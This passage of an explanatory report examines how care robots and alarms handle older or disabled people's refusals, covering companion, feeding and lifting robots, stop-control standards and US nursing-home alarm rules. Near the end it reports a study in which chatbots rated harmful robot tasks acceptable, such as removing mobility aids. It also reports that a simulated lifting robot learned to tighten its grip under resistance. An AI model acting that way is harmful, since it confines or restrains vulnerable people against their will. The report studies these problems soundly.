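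The resident refused the robot but seemed willing to exercise with a person. However, the same manager said that staff did not have time for the daily exercises physiotherapists requested, and that SARA could take them over. If nobody comes instead, a resident who turns down the robot also loses the exercise, and a note that she "declined exercises" would omit the reason.

Another resident in disability care became stressed because they felt obliged to engage with SARA. Staff could easily miss this kind of objection, since a person who feels obliged may go along with the activity. In dementia care, SARA sometimes made distressed residents more distressed, which staff mostly attributed to the extra stimulation. They recommended keeping the volume constant across videos.

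SARA was also less calming for agitated residents who walked around, because it could not follow them. This is a drawback for residents who want the music, but it also lets residents refuse the robot easily by walking away. Some dementia care staff wanted the robot to move by remote control, while some disability care staff thought residents would find this unpredictable. A mobile SARA might also follow residents who are trying to get away from it.

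### Robots that help staff get past a refusal

Care staff also use companion robots to get other care done. One resident with dementia often complained during her morning care, so staff made her a programme of songs on SARA. She sang along, and they finished the whole routine. In the Danish study, a carer used Lovot during a shift change to calm a man who wanted to go home. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) reports that staff in Irish nursing homes used robotic pets to encourage residents to get out of bed or take their medicines.

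This can be good care. If the woman complained because her morning wash was dull or frightening, the songs dealt with the cause. But if she complained because her shoulder hurt, the songs may have hidden the only sign of the pain, and the next carer will have no reason to check. Staff should still record the complaint, even if the singing ended it. They should also record that the man wanted to go home. In the United Kingdom, a resident's objections now help to determine whether a home is depriving them of liberty, and staff could leave an objection out of the notes because a robot soothed the resident.

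### A robot that nobody bothered to refuse

Some residents take so little notice of a robot that they never refuse it. *Placing a Robot* (Ramirez-Nethersole, 2026) follows the first seven weeks of Temi, a mobile robot with a touchscreen, in a nursing home near Barcelona in 2023. The project team had programmed Temi to give mealtime reminders, news and weather forecasts, to hold conversations, and to take part in the weekly music session. Thirty women from the sections for healthier and more independent residents could choose whether to use it.

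Residents mostly left the robot, Temi, alone. They asked it for good news or a song, and one asked when she could go home, but it almost never answered their questions. One woman said she and the robot did not get along very well because it had no time for chit-chat. The organiser of the music session usually held residents' hands, but she had to stand beside Temi to operate it, so staff stopped using it in the session. One morning a care worker switched Temi on and left the room. A few minutes later a colleague radioed her to come and turn it off "because it had gone mad". It was following someone around and not responding to commands.

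Temi ended up switched off at the back of the dining hall most of the time, and one resident thought it had got lost. Residents were reluctant at first when Ramirez-Nethersole asked for interviews. They said the robot had nothing to do with them, and they were afraid of saying something ignorant about it. A usage log would show only that the women rarely used Temi, not whether they disliked it, thought it was meant for someone cleverer, or had given up on getting an answer.

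Two women in Hung and colleagues' Lovot study gave a related reason, that the robots were for "more needy" residents. Both groups seem not to have wanted to see themselves as the sort of person who has a robot. Frau Hermann seems to have felt the same when the other patients shook their heads, and better software would not have changed her mind.

### A guardian's signature and a resident's assent

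Some participants in the Danish study signed their own consent forms, but a spouse, daughter or son signed as guardian for most. This is surprising because the study set out to recruit people with mild dementia. Many people with mild dementia can understand a simple explanation of what a robotic pet does, and could probably have decided for themselves.

A guardian's consent lets staff offer the robot, but the resident can still refuse it. With continuing assent, staff check at every session whether the resident is willing, and stop if she shows that she is not. They can use this alongside a guardian's consent or, as with Mr Lee in Canada, for someone who has no guardian and would otherwise be left out.

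Taking a robot away when a resident rejects it can protect someone who cannot say why she objects. Suppose Mrs Adams's daughter has signed the consent form, and an assistant puts Paro, the robotic seal, on her mother's lap. Mrs Adams pushes it onto the floor, and the assistant takes it away without asking her to justify herself. The practice works well in a simple case like this because her dissent counts even though nobody can explain it.

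It works less well if Mrs Adams sits still with the seal on her lap and looks at the wall. She has not objected, and an assistant who hopes the trial will succeed may record a calm session. Staff should therefore look for signs that she wants the robot, such as stroking or leaning towards it, and take it away if there are none. Someone else with no stake in the trial could also watch some sessions. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that staff can misread gestures. In the Danish study, staff who knew the residents ran the sessions and rated the results, so their judgement was better informed but less independent.

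Staff also cannot learn from the practice what to change. Perhaps Mrs Adams loved the seal on Monday and pushed it away on Tuesday because a neighbour laughed at her. Unlike Frau Hermann, she cannot explain that she was embarrassed, so staff may write "does not like Paro" and never bring it back. They would avoid imposing an unwanted robot on her, but she would lose something she enjoyed.

Continuing assent also depends on someone being present to notice a refusal. Hung and colleagues left a Paro at one home after their project ended, and when they came to collect it, they found staff had placed it with residents without supervision. The researchers saw no safety problem, but a resident who could not push the robot away would have had to wait for someone to notice.

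Relatives can also make the mistake of objecting to a robot that the resident wants. In the Paro study, one woman was delighted to join a group session with the seal, but her son found it embarrassing and childish. He changed his mind after discussing it with his sibling. If his consent had been necessary and he had refused, his mother would have missed something she clearly wanted, and staff might have recorded the decision as protecting her dignity.

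### Giving up too soon, or taking away a robot that someone loves

Staff who withdraw a robot at every sign of dissent may give up too early. In the SARA interviews, some residents' interest varied with the moment or the day, and staff thought that the robot's effects sometimes appeared within minutes and sometimes only after several weeks. If a resident rejects the robot one afternoon, the cause could be a poor night's sleep. But several weeks of offers would be miserable for someone who disliked the robot from the start. A reasonable compromise would be to offer it a few times, at different hours and with different people present, and then stop until the resident shows some interest. Staff would need to record each attempt so that later shifts know how many offers the resident has already had.

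Residents can also become too attached to robotic pets. Koh and colleagues interviewed 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes, but only seven of the interviewees had used robotic pets with residents. One resident became so possessive of her pet that she would not let anyone else hold it, although other women in the home wanted to. The home tried to get more robotic pets. Another resident kept getting up to fetch milk from the kitchen for hers. She could not walk there safely on her own and grew irritated when staff stopped her.

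When attachment disrupted residents' daily routines, staff in some homes discussed the problem as a team and gradually stopped using the robot. This may be right for a woman who risks a broken hip several times a day by getting up to fetch milk for her robot pet. But she may refuse to give the pet up, especially if she believes it is alive, and that refusal deserves as much attention as a refusal to accept one. If a carer brought the milk, she could keep the pet and stay in her chair, though this would also encourage her to believe it was real. Staff in the study mostly did not regard attachment as harmful in itself, but worried when it began to affect a resident's well-being.

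One person in the SARA interviews feared that some residents with intellectual disabilities might become so attached to the robot that they responded less to staff. The study did not report that this had happened.

### Companions that speak first

ElliQ is a tabletop robot that the Israeli company Intuition Robotics makes for older people who live alone. It looks like a small lamp beside a touchscreen. Unlike a robot seal left in a cupboard, it could pester its user. According to Fortune (2026), it can light up and speak when the user enters the room, and suggest stretching exercises. The FAQ on the ElliQ website says the robot is not suitable for people with severe cognitive impairment. Most users can therefore presumably refuse in words, which makes it more important to know how the robot responds.

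Dor Skuler, chief executive of Intuition Robotics, says that the company's robot, ElliQ, starts about 60% of interactions (Wessling, 2025, *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics*). Its software calculates a confidence score for whether this is a good moment to interrupt. Depending on the score, ElliQ either turns to the user and talks or does something less intrusive, such as turning on a light or flashing a message on the screen. Skuler gives a figure of 45 contacts a day in a later article (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026, *Negotiating independence*). If both figures refer to the same kind of contact, ElliQ starts about 27 a day, or roughly one every 35 minutes over a 16-hour day.

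*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses Intuition Robotics' design principles, one of which is that the robot limits its daily overtures so that users do not come to rely on it too much. The principle does not specify how many overtures are allowed. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Skuler, work for the company, so the paper is a good guide to what the company intends but not an independent test of how the robot behaves.

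| What the user does | What the company's material describes |
|---|---|
| Does not answer | ElliQ turns off its microphones after a few seconds |
| Rejects a goal that a caregiver suggested | ElliQ does not promote the goal |
| Shows a dislike for some activities | ElliQ adapts its suggestions over time |
| Says no to one suggestion | The FAQ and the code of ethics contain no rule on repeating it, but both promise that ElliQ shares information only with the user's permission |

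The last row covers the most ordinary case, in which a user says "not today" to a stretching exercise. Neither document states whether ElliQ will suggest it again in an hour, tomorrow or never. In its *AI Code of Ethics*, updated in May 2026, Intuition Robotics promises that the user's wishes will guide all interactions. But a more detailed principle in the same code states only that these wishes should govern the robot's unprompted recommendations "when possible", and does not explain when it would be impossible.

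Nobody else should hear about a refusal unless the user has agreed to share it. Under the code, the robot will share data only with her explicit and specific permission, and according to the FAQ, it passes information to relatives or a caregiver only if she tells it to. It is less clear how much a given permission covers. Oitzman and Demaitre report that ElliQ can alert clinicians and relatives to shifts in sleep, mood or daily activity. If a week of declined walks counts as a shift in activity, a woman who agreed to health alerts may find that her daughter knows about them. She would need to know whether declined walks count before she agreed.

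The accounts also differ on goals that come from doctors and nurses. Oitzman and Demaitre report that ElliQ needs the user's consent to adopt a goal, even one a clinician recommended. But Berlinger and colleagues write that once a user connects ElliQ to health professionals, the professionals set some of the goals, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders. A user might reasonably think she can turn down a medication reminder just as she can a stretching exercise, and only discover the difference when the reminder comes back.

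An ElliQ user can reject the robot, though this takes some effort. ElliQ has a power button and stops working without electricity, but according to the FAQ, users don't need to turn it off because it goes quiet and dims its screen at night. Users can cancel their subscription at any time but must then return the robot, and the company charges $1,500 if the robot does not arrive within 45 days. The company reports that more than 90% of users of its wellness coaching stay for the first month. The figure does not include reasons for leaving, and some of those who stay may have learned to ignore the robot.

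Hyodol, a South Korean talking doll for older people who live alone, starts conversations without being prompted. Anyone choosing between such companions for a parent can ask each maker how soon the device repeats a suggestion after the user says no, whether the user can permanently block a topic, and who is told about a refusal.

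## Robots that feed, lift and move people

Feeding and lifting robots work directly on the body, which makes them harder to refuse than a pill dispenser that a person can ignore or a robotic seal that staff can carry out of the room. A feeding arm brings a spoon to a person's lips, and a lifting robot takes a person's whole weight and may already be holding them by the time they object. The weakness or paralysis that makes someone need the robot may also leave them unable to speak up, push it away or reach a button.

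Stopping a lift partway can also be dangerous. A care assistant who starts to raise Mrs Adams from her bed and feels her stiffen can lower her back onto the mattress within a second or two. If a robot freezes at the same moment, she is left hanging in the air, and if it lets go, she falls. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the robot can recognise resistance and what it does when she resists.

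### Nine patients, one robot and a lot of yogurt

Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) studied a feeding robot at a public hospital in Barcelona that specialises in geriatric and palliative care. About half the hospital's patients need help eating. The robot, Nyam, was a modified version of Obi, a commercial feeding arm. Engineers had added a camera to find the patient's mouth, a screen with a face, and a speaker.

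Nine patients aged 52 to 86, all with severe mobility problems, ate a dairy snack with the robot on five days each, making 45 meals. Three patients used each version of the robot:

- With the button version, the patient pressed once for the arm to scoop up food, again to bring the spoon close, and a third time to send it back.
- With the gesture version, the arm scooped when the patient looked at it, offered the food when the patient's mouth opened, and returned once the patient had taken it.
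- The talking version worked like the gesture version, but if the patient did not respond within a set time, it could prompt them to carry on eating, first by voice and then by voice and a movement of the arm.

The button version gives patients the most control over each bite because it is designed to move only when they press. The gesture version suits someone who cannot press a button, but its signals are more ambiguous, since a patient who opens his mouth to say "no" also gives the signal for "feed me". A 52-year-old man said that he ended up eating "a little bit mechanically" and that it was like being part of the robot himself. He was content with this, but it suggests that opening the mouth can become a habit, which makes it a poor sign of agreement.

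Some patients who were very weak grew tired and said that was enough before they had finished their yogurt. As Vallès-Peris and colleagues describe them, none of the three versions of the robot had a command for ending a meal early. Patients could still stop because a roboticist, a nurse and a health assistant attended every meal and could hear them.

Without those people, the talking version would have had trouble telling refusal from distraction. The engineers had designed the robot to win back the patient's attention, and its records included the number of times it lost it. A patient who looks away because the television is on may welcome a reminder, but the same reminder pressures a patient who is full to keep eating, and the log will record his refusal as a lapse of attention.

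The engineers built in two physical safeguards. A magnet held the spoon so that it would come off in a collision, and the arm stopped if the force on its motors passed a set limit. These could protect a patient who knocked the spoon away, though the arm would not detect why it had stopped. For Miguel, a patient who could move only his head and one hand, the roboticist set the spoon to stop one or two centimetres from his mouth. The gap had to be small because he could barely move his head, but it still left the last movement to him.

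Patients had far less say over the food. Early on, the robot could serve only skimmed yogurt, because rice pudding fell off the spoon and custard ran out of it. Miguel asked for custard but was given yogurt. A 64-year-old man who had tried custard complained that the robot tipped its spoon and spilled the custard. These patients could refuse a spoonful but could not swap it for something they preferred, which is often what people want when they refuse food.

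### The audience at the bedside

Staff and visitors affected the meals at least as much as the robot's design did. Calibrating the robot took about 20 minutes a day, and sometimes 45, for a snack that lasted roughly ten minutes. On one visit, seven or more people crowded into a small shared room while the other patient groaned about the pain in his leg. Grandchildren came to see the robot, relatives made video calls to watch it, and a hospital director dropped in on a patient who usually spent the day alone.

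In an interview, an 86-year-old woman said she did not like the feeding robot. Asked whether she wanted to go on eating with it, she said, "Yes, with many people," and confirmed that she meant the people who came with it. She wanted company at her snack, but a satisfaction survey might have counted her as a keen user of the robot.

Vallès-Peris and colleagues argue that autonomy comes from a person's whole network of care, and that the robot helped by drawing more people into it. They call the robot's ability to relate to others its capacity for "heteronomy". The interviews support the idea, but they also give reason to doubt buying such robots to save labour. If the nurse leaves once the arm starts moving, the patient loses company and the person who would understand when they say "that's enough".

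An audience can also make it harder to refuse. One 74-year-old man, speaking of the people who fed him, said the important thing was that his helper was comfortable. Someone that considerate might well accept another spoonful rather than disappoint the people who had come to see the robot work. The researchers reported that patients viewed the disruption positively, but acknowledged that the special attention of a pilot can itself produce good reviews.

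The length and pace of the meals did not differ noticeably between the three versions, but a test with three patients per version was unlikely to reveal a small difference. No patient coughed, vomited or inhaled food. The hospital excluded anyone with dementia or delirium, so the pilot provides no evidence about someone like Mrs Adams, who might clamp her mouth shut without being able to explain why.

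### Hug, the lift that staff stopped using

Japanese engineers have tried harder to automate lifting than any other care task. Care workers in Japan lift patients about 40 times a day on average, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

One earlier attempt was Hug, a wheeled lifting device from the Japanese company Fuji. A seated person leans forward onto its padded support, the machine lifts them, and a care worker wheels them to a chair or toilet. The anthropologist James Wright followed its trial in a nursing home in Kanagawa, south of Tokyo, and described it in *Inside Japan's long experiment in automating elder care* (2023). Staff stopped using Hug after a few days because wheeling it between rooms was cumbersome and took time away from residents, and because it could lift only a few of the residents comfortably.

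Here the staff refused to use Hug and went back to lifting residents by hand, which was probably worse for their backs. But when a resident was frightened of being moved, the person lifting her could feel her pull away. Hug also required some cooperation from residents, since it is difficult to use with someone who will not lean forward.

Transfer aids remain uncommon in Japan. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports that 9.1% of residential care facilities there use one every day, while 66.7% use bed sensors daily, even though transfer aids are better subsidised.

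### AIREC and the dummy that could not object

In November 2026, a team from the University of Edinburgh, Waseda University in Tokyo and other institutions showed a humanoid robot moving a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human help. The robot, AIREC, has a human-like upper body on a wheeled base. Humanoid robots had lifted people between 2006 and 2015, but a caregiver had done part of the work, such as raising the legs. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) presents AIREC's transfer as the first of its kind by a humanoid moving a medical mannequin without human intervention.

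The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg, about as much as a small child. It wore jeans and a jumper, and the team had loosely wrapped its wrists and knees together to make it easier to handle. The robot had learned the lift in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and learns to favour those that score well. For the physical demonstration, the team replayed movements from the trained software at a third of their original speed. The replay was open-loop, meaning the robot did not adjust its plan to what was happening in its arms. The same movements sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

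This was an engineering advance, but it could not have tested a refusal because a mannequin cannot stiffen, grab the bed rail or ask to be put down. If the robot had met resistance, it would have continued its recorded movement until it finished or triggered an automatic stop. AIREC is also too weak to lift most adults. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would take about 375 newton-metres of torque at each shoulder, but the robot's motors are rated for 220.

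The simulation came closer to a struggle, because Miller and colleagues trained one version of the robot to cope with spasms and tremors by applying random pushes to the simulated person's chest. The pushes were 300 to 500 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 to 50 kg, and came on average at one time step in ten. The robot learned to wrap its left hand over the person's shoulder, bring its right hand nearer the chest and hold the body closer to its own. Nobody had programmed it to tighten its grip. Training produced the tighter hold because it was the best way to complete the transfer.

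The scoring rule helps to explain why. The robot earns points for moving the person along a suggested path towards the chair, but the software multiplies those points by a "gate":

gate = 1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/k))

Here *d* is the largest distance between selected points on the robot's hands and forearms and their matching points on the person's body, *d₀* is 30 cm, and *k* sets how sharply the gate closes. While the robot holds the person close, the gate is near 1 and progress earns almost its full score. As *d* grows past 30 cm, the gate falls towards 0 and progress earns almost nothing. Without this rule and the team's other additions, the simulated robot sometimes threw the person or carried them upside down by the ankles. Other parts of the score reward placing the person accurately in the chair, and the attempt ends if the robot drops the person, but no part rewards taking the person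 back to bed if they change their mind.

The robot detects both a spasm and a refusal as force on the chest, and it has learned to respond to that force by holding more firmly. That could be the right response for a man whose muscles jerk but who wants to reach his chair. But Mrs Adams is pushing because she wants to get away, so the robot would be tightening its grip on a person who is struggling, which a care worker would recognise as restraint. The designers could add simulated refusals to the training and reward the robot for gently returning the person to the mattress, but it would still need a way to tell refusals from spasms.

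Miller and colleagues say AIREC still needs stronger motors, touch sensors over the whole body and better safety guarantees, among other things, and they do not claim that it is ready for people. Their case for the work deserves weight, because someone who depends on a caregiver for every transfer can leave bed only when a caregiver is free, and a robot that came when called would let her choose her own time. That freedom would be worth much more if she could also change her mind during the transfer.

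### What a stop button can and cannot do in mid-lift

The emergency stops Miller and colleagues describe for AIREC protect the robot's balance and joints. One triggers when the robot's calculated point of balance leaves a square 12 cm across. Others trigger when a joint strains too hard or is too far from its commanded position, and these stops happened often while the robot was lowering the mannequin into the wheelchair. The paper describes no control for the person being carried to use.

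There are several ways to provide one, and they suit different people.

| Mechanism | Who can use it | What should happen in mid-lift |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Anyone who can reach and press it, which usually means a carer, unless the maker puts a second button in the person's hand | The arms stop moving but keep holding, and then someone chooses whether to go back or down into the chair |
| Releasing a held control | Whoever is holding it, including a resident with a steady grip | The same, and it also works if the operator faints or walks off |
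| A go-ahead for each movement | Anyone with one reliable signal, such as a press, a look or a word | The robot pauses for permission only where the bed or chair supports the person |
| Sensing resistance | Potentially someone who cannot speak or press anything | The robot slows, keeps its hold without tightening it, and lowers the person onto the nearest safe surface |

A single stop button is simple, and anyone nearby can press it in an emergency. But a woman lying across a robot's arms may not be able to reach a button on its chest or remember what it is for. With a control that must be held down, the machine moves only while somebody keeps agreeing by pressing it, and letting go stops it. Many ordinary electric hoists work this way, with the carer holding down a key on the handset. If the resident held the control, it would suit someone with good hands much better than someone with a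 tremor, whose lift would keep halting, or someone whose fingers clench when she is afraid, whose lift would keep moving.

Nyam's button version waited for a go-ahead before each movement, and this method adapts well to lifting if the pauses come in the right places. A robot could ask before touching Mrs Adams, again once its arms were under her but the mattress still carried her weight, and again when she was sitting in the chair but the robot still held her. She could refuse at any of these points without danger. Once she is in the air, nobody can honour a "no" instantly, so the robot should get her clearest agreement just before it takes her weight and keep the lift as short as possible.

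Sensing is the only one of the four that might work for a person who can neither speak nor operate a control, but it is also the least reliable. Nyam's force limit could stop the arm when something blocked it, but a patient who turned her face away without touching the spoon would not trigger it. A limit sensitive enough to detect faint resistance will also react to coughs, tremors and a shifting hip. False alarms matter less in feeding, where the arm can withdraw the spoon, than in lifting, where each one keeps a frightened person off the ground longer.

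A human supervisor solves only part of this. The AIREC team also had an expert steer the robot remotely through the lift with a puppet-like copy of it, but the mannequin kept slipping faster than the expert could react. A nurse with a stop button might be just as slow to respond to a slip, but she would be much better at noticing that Mrs Adams was crying.

### Who owns the stop

Safety rules cover stopping a robot, but mostly to prevent injury. ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the main international safety standard for personal care robots, including machines that carry people or physically assist them. It excludes robots that count as medical devices, which have their own rules. The International Organization for Standardization has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally.

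ISO 13482 provides for emergency stops, which a person triggers, and protective stops, which the robot's own safety system triggers. AIREC's reactions to lost balance and overloaded joints resemble protective stops. The maker decides where to put the manual controls based largely on its assessment of the risks. Such an assessment isn't meant to cover a person who is in no danger but would like to go back to bed, so a maker could meet the standard and still leave her without a stop control of her own.

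IEC 63310, published in 2025 and sometimes called the eldercare robot standard, sets performance criteria for assisted-living robots in connected homes. It mainly covers how well a robot carries out its functions, so a lifting robot's compliance does not show that the older person being lifted can stop it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A robot carrying someone therefore can't be stopped by cutting its power if that would drop the person.

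But this stop is for the overseer. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which in a nursing home would normally mean staff. The Act allows a maker to give the resident a stop as well, but Article 14 does not require it. An older woman who buys a feeding robot for her own use at home is not a "deployer" under the Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

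Not every care robot will be high-risk. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, AI that is a regulated product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. A feeding arm that its maker may certify alone could therefore be exempt from the duty on high-risk systems. The 2024 text applies these product rules from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028.

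### Putting the wheelchair in the corner

A robot can also move a person against her will, or keep her where she is, without touching her. If it takes away her walking frame, she can no longer leave the room or walk away from the robot. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would approve of this. The study appeared in a journal in November 2025.

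The researchers tested four chatbots available in December 2023, without using a physical robot. They told the chatbots to imagine a language model controlling a robot with arms, accurate descriptions of its surroundings and the ability to speak to people. The chatbots then rated a list of tasks in a table. The list included 31 harmful tasks, such as theft, blackmail and removing mobility aids, as well as ordinary ones such as making coffee. Each chatbot rated the tasks twice, once for feasibility alone and once for both feasibility and acceptability.

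| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 |

Moving a user's mobility aids into a corner was the only harmful task that all four models accepted, so it must have been the one harmful task that Copilot failed to reject. In a Carnegie Mellon University statement on the journal version, Lindahl (2025) reports that the models "overwhelmingly approved" the command to remove a mobility aid, and that people who rely on such aids compare losing one to having a leg broken.

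The result is poor evidence about the models a company would put in a care robot today, because each table came from a single run and the chatbots are three years old. The task also left out whether the user had agreed. Care assistants regularly move walking frames out of the way, often because the owner has asked them to. Azeem and colleagues argue that the models should have rejected the task because it didn't mention permission. In a care home, a robot could at least ask the owner first.

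The wording of the tasks also mattered. All four chatbots rejected "sexual predation" when the researchers named it, but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Orders in a care home are worded just as plainly. A tired assistant might tell a robot to put Mrs Adams's walking frame by the wall so that nobody trips over it. This would confine her, but a robot that checks only for alarming words would not recognise the harm.

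When the chatbots in the study had to rate acceptability as well as feasibility, wrong decisions fell from about a fifth of the tasks to about an eighth. This suggests an easy improvement for robots, whose software could assess acceptability before each action and check whether the person affected has agreed.

Azeem and colleagues count it as safe when a model wrongly refuses a harmless task, since the robot then does nothing. That is reasonable for tasks involving coffee or walking frames, but it would be wrong for a robot already carrying someone, because the robot must keep holding the person and then set them down, even if it should never have picked them up.

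## Bed and chair alarms in US nursing homes

A bed or chair alarm sounds when a resident starts to get up, so that staff can reach her before she falls. It applies no force, but American inspectors may treat it as a restraint if the noise makes her afraid to move.

### How a noise can keep someone in a chair

The alarm is often a pressure-sensitive pad that sounds when the resident's weight comes off it. Other versions use a cord clipped to the resident's clothes, a mat beside the bed, a sensor in a seat belt or an infrared beam. Regulators call all of these position-change alarms. The term excludes alarms on doors and lifts, which warn staff that someone is wandering somewhere unsafe.

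Suppose Mrs Adams lives in a US nursing home and has an alarm pad on her chair. After lunch she needs the toilet and leans forward. The alarm goes off, people at the next table look round, and an assistant hurries over and tells her to sit down. She doesn't know what the noise is for, but she learns that it comes when she moves, and after a week she stops leaning forward.

A resident who stops getting up may wet herself because she no longer tries to reach the toilet, and her legs will weaken from not standing. Her alarm also sounds less often, so a manager who counts alarms could conclude that she has become safer.

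In a Massachusetts case study, residents with alarms stopped moving altogether to avoid setting them off. A leaflet quotes the case study and is reproduced alongside *Advance Guidance for Appendix PP*, an undated draft memo from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets the rules for nursing home inspections.

### From background noise to possible restraint

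Some criticism of the alarms came through a contractor of CMS, the agency that oversees nursing home inspections. In *Rethinking the Use of Position Change Alarms*, a paper for this Rhode Island quality organisation, Rader, Frank and Brady (2007) argued that alarms harm people much as restraints do, by keeping them still.

In March 2009 CMS told inspectors that homes could become less institutional by ending the widespread, long-term use of alarms that residents can hear. It suggested using them only for a few residents, to find out why those residents were getting up. The draft memo, which has a 2015 reference number, stated that alarms may meet the definition of a restraint. It also said that inspectors would not fault homes solely for giving up alarms, provided the homes had other plans to prevent falls.

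The restraint guidance took effect in November 2017. According to *De-implementing and sustaining an intervention to eliminate nursing home resident bed and chair alarms* (2021), CMS "classified these alarms as restraints". The guidance's current wording is narrower, because whether an alarm counts as a restraint depends on how it affects the particular resident.

That wording appears in CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025), issued in April. CMS replaced it in July to make technical changes, none of which affected the section on physical restraints. CMS's *Revision History for LTC Survey Process Documents and Files* (2026), updated on 13 August, lists no new edition of the appendix for 2026.

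### The test that inspectors apply

Under the guidance, a device counts as a physical restraint only if it is attached to or next to the resident's body, restricts her movement, and is hard for her to remove. "Hard to remove" means that she cannot deliberately take it off in the same way that staff put it on. A pad under Mrs Adams is close enough to her body, and she probably could not remove it because of her dementia. Whether it restricts her movement depends on how she responds to the alarm's noise.

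CMS's examples of restraint include an alarm that makes a resident "afraid to move to avoid setting off the alarm". She may stay still because the noise embarrasses her or annoys her and the staff, even if she doesn't think it signals danger.

An alarm that acts as a restraint must meet the same rules as any other restraint. The home must identify a medical symptom that requires it, obtain a practitioner's order, show that gentler measures failed, and keep reviewing whether it is needed. CMS states that falls generally do not count as such a symptom. The resident or her representative can refuse the restraint or withdraw consent at any time, and staff must then record the refusal and find another way to meet her needs.

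Inspectors open a restraint investigation whenever they see a position-change alarm. They follow a checklist, CMS's *Physical Restraints Critical Element Pathway* (2023), which has them watch whether the resident hesitates to move and whether she pulls or picks at the device. They ask her how the alarm makes her feel and whether it changes how she moves. They describe the device and avoid the word "restraint", because people may not recognise the device as one. They also ask what staff do when a resident wants a device taken off.

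The records may show whether the resident has become weaker, more withdrawn or incontinent since staff began using the alarm. A second checklist, CMS's *Accidents Critical Element Pathway* (2025), has inspectors look for evidence that the alarm has prevented falls, that fear of it restricts the resident, or that staff use it in place of supervision.

The test is hardest to apply to people like Mrs Adams. She may be unable to explain that she is frightened, and an inspector who sees her sitting quietly cannot tell whether she is afraid or content. Comparing her movement before and after the alarm was fitted would help, but if staff fitted it on the day she arrived, they have no record of how she moved without it.

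### Do the alarms prevent falls?

Most of the good evidence comes from hospitals. Shorr and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use*, ran a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole groups rather than individual patients. They matched 16 nursing units in one urban US hospital into pairs and followed 27,672 patients over 18 months. Staff on half the units received training and technical support to use bed alarms. The other units had alarms available, but nobody promoted their use.

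The training raised alarm use to about 64 days per 1,000 patient-days, compared with fewer than 2 on the comparison units. Falls did not change significantly (risk ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), and neither did injuries or the use of physical restraints. The interval is too wide to rule out a modest increase or decrease in falls.

Later work has not found a clear benefit either. A 2018 Cochrane review combined two hospital trials and estimated a relative risk of falling of 0.93 with alarms, according to Haines, Botti and colleagues (2021), in *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*. The confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so alarms might have cut the risk by more than half or more than doubled it. In another trial, of alarms with wireless motion sensors, somewhat more patients fell while the alarms were in use, though the difference could have been due to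 chance.

In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Melbourne researchers Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) then randomised 18 hospital wards to reduce or eliminate their use of alarms, with each pair of wards changing over in a different month. Hospital managers and clinicians had decided beforehand that alarms would be worth their cost and disturbance only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 bed days. The researchers tested whether they could rule out an increase in falls of that size.

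| | Alarm use reduced | Alarms eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share of patients with an alarm | 7.6 points | 10.3 points |
| Estimated increase in falls per 1,000 bed days | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Largest increase compatible with the data (one-sided 95% limit) | 2.00 | 3.68 |
| Could the researchers rule out two extra falls? | Yes, just | No |

Reducing alarms therefore barely passed, and the result for eliminating them remained uncertain. Patients on the wards that eliminated alarms said alarms disturbed their sleep less often, but they did not rate their sleep better overall. Those wards also had fewer call bells within patients' reach, which could have caused some falls unrelated to the missing alarms.

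Both trials could have missed a sizeable effect on the patients who used alarms, because most patients never had one. On the Melbourne wards that eliminated alarms, only about one patient in ten had an alarm removed. If the change affected nobody else, those patients' fall rate would have had to rise by about 19 per 1,000 bed days to raise the ward's overall rate by two. That increase is nearly twice the wards' average rate before the change. The trials give good reason to doubt that more alarms make a ward safer, but they cannot show whether an alarm helps a particular patient.

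Evidence from nursing homes is even weaker. *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care* (2019), a systematic review, described earlier research as relatively scant. Individual homes report encouraging results from removing alarms. The director of nursing at Oakview Terrace in Freeman, South Dakota, said that falls decreased after staff removed all restraints, including alarms, and that the alarms had been waking residents and their roommates.

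CMS's guidance on accidents, in *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2024), cites nursing homes that removed their alarms as showing that falls decrease when staff replace alarms with other measures, such as checking regularly what residents need and moving staff to the hours when most falls happen. But the extra checks could explain the whole improvement, and a home where falls rose after it removed its alarms would have little reason to publicise this. The reports suggest that a home can manage without alarms if it takes these other measures, but they are poor evidence for simply switching the alarms off.

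### The case for keeping them

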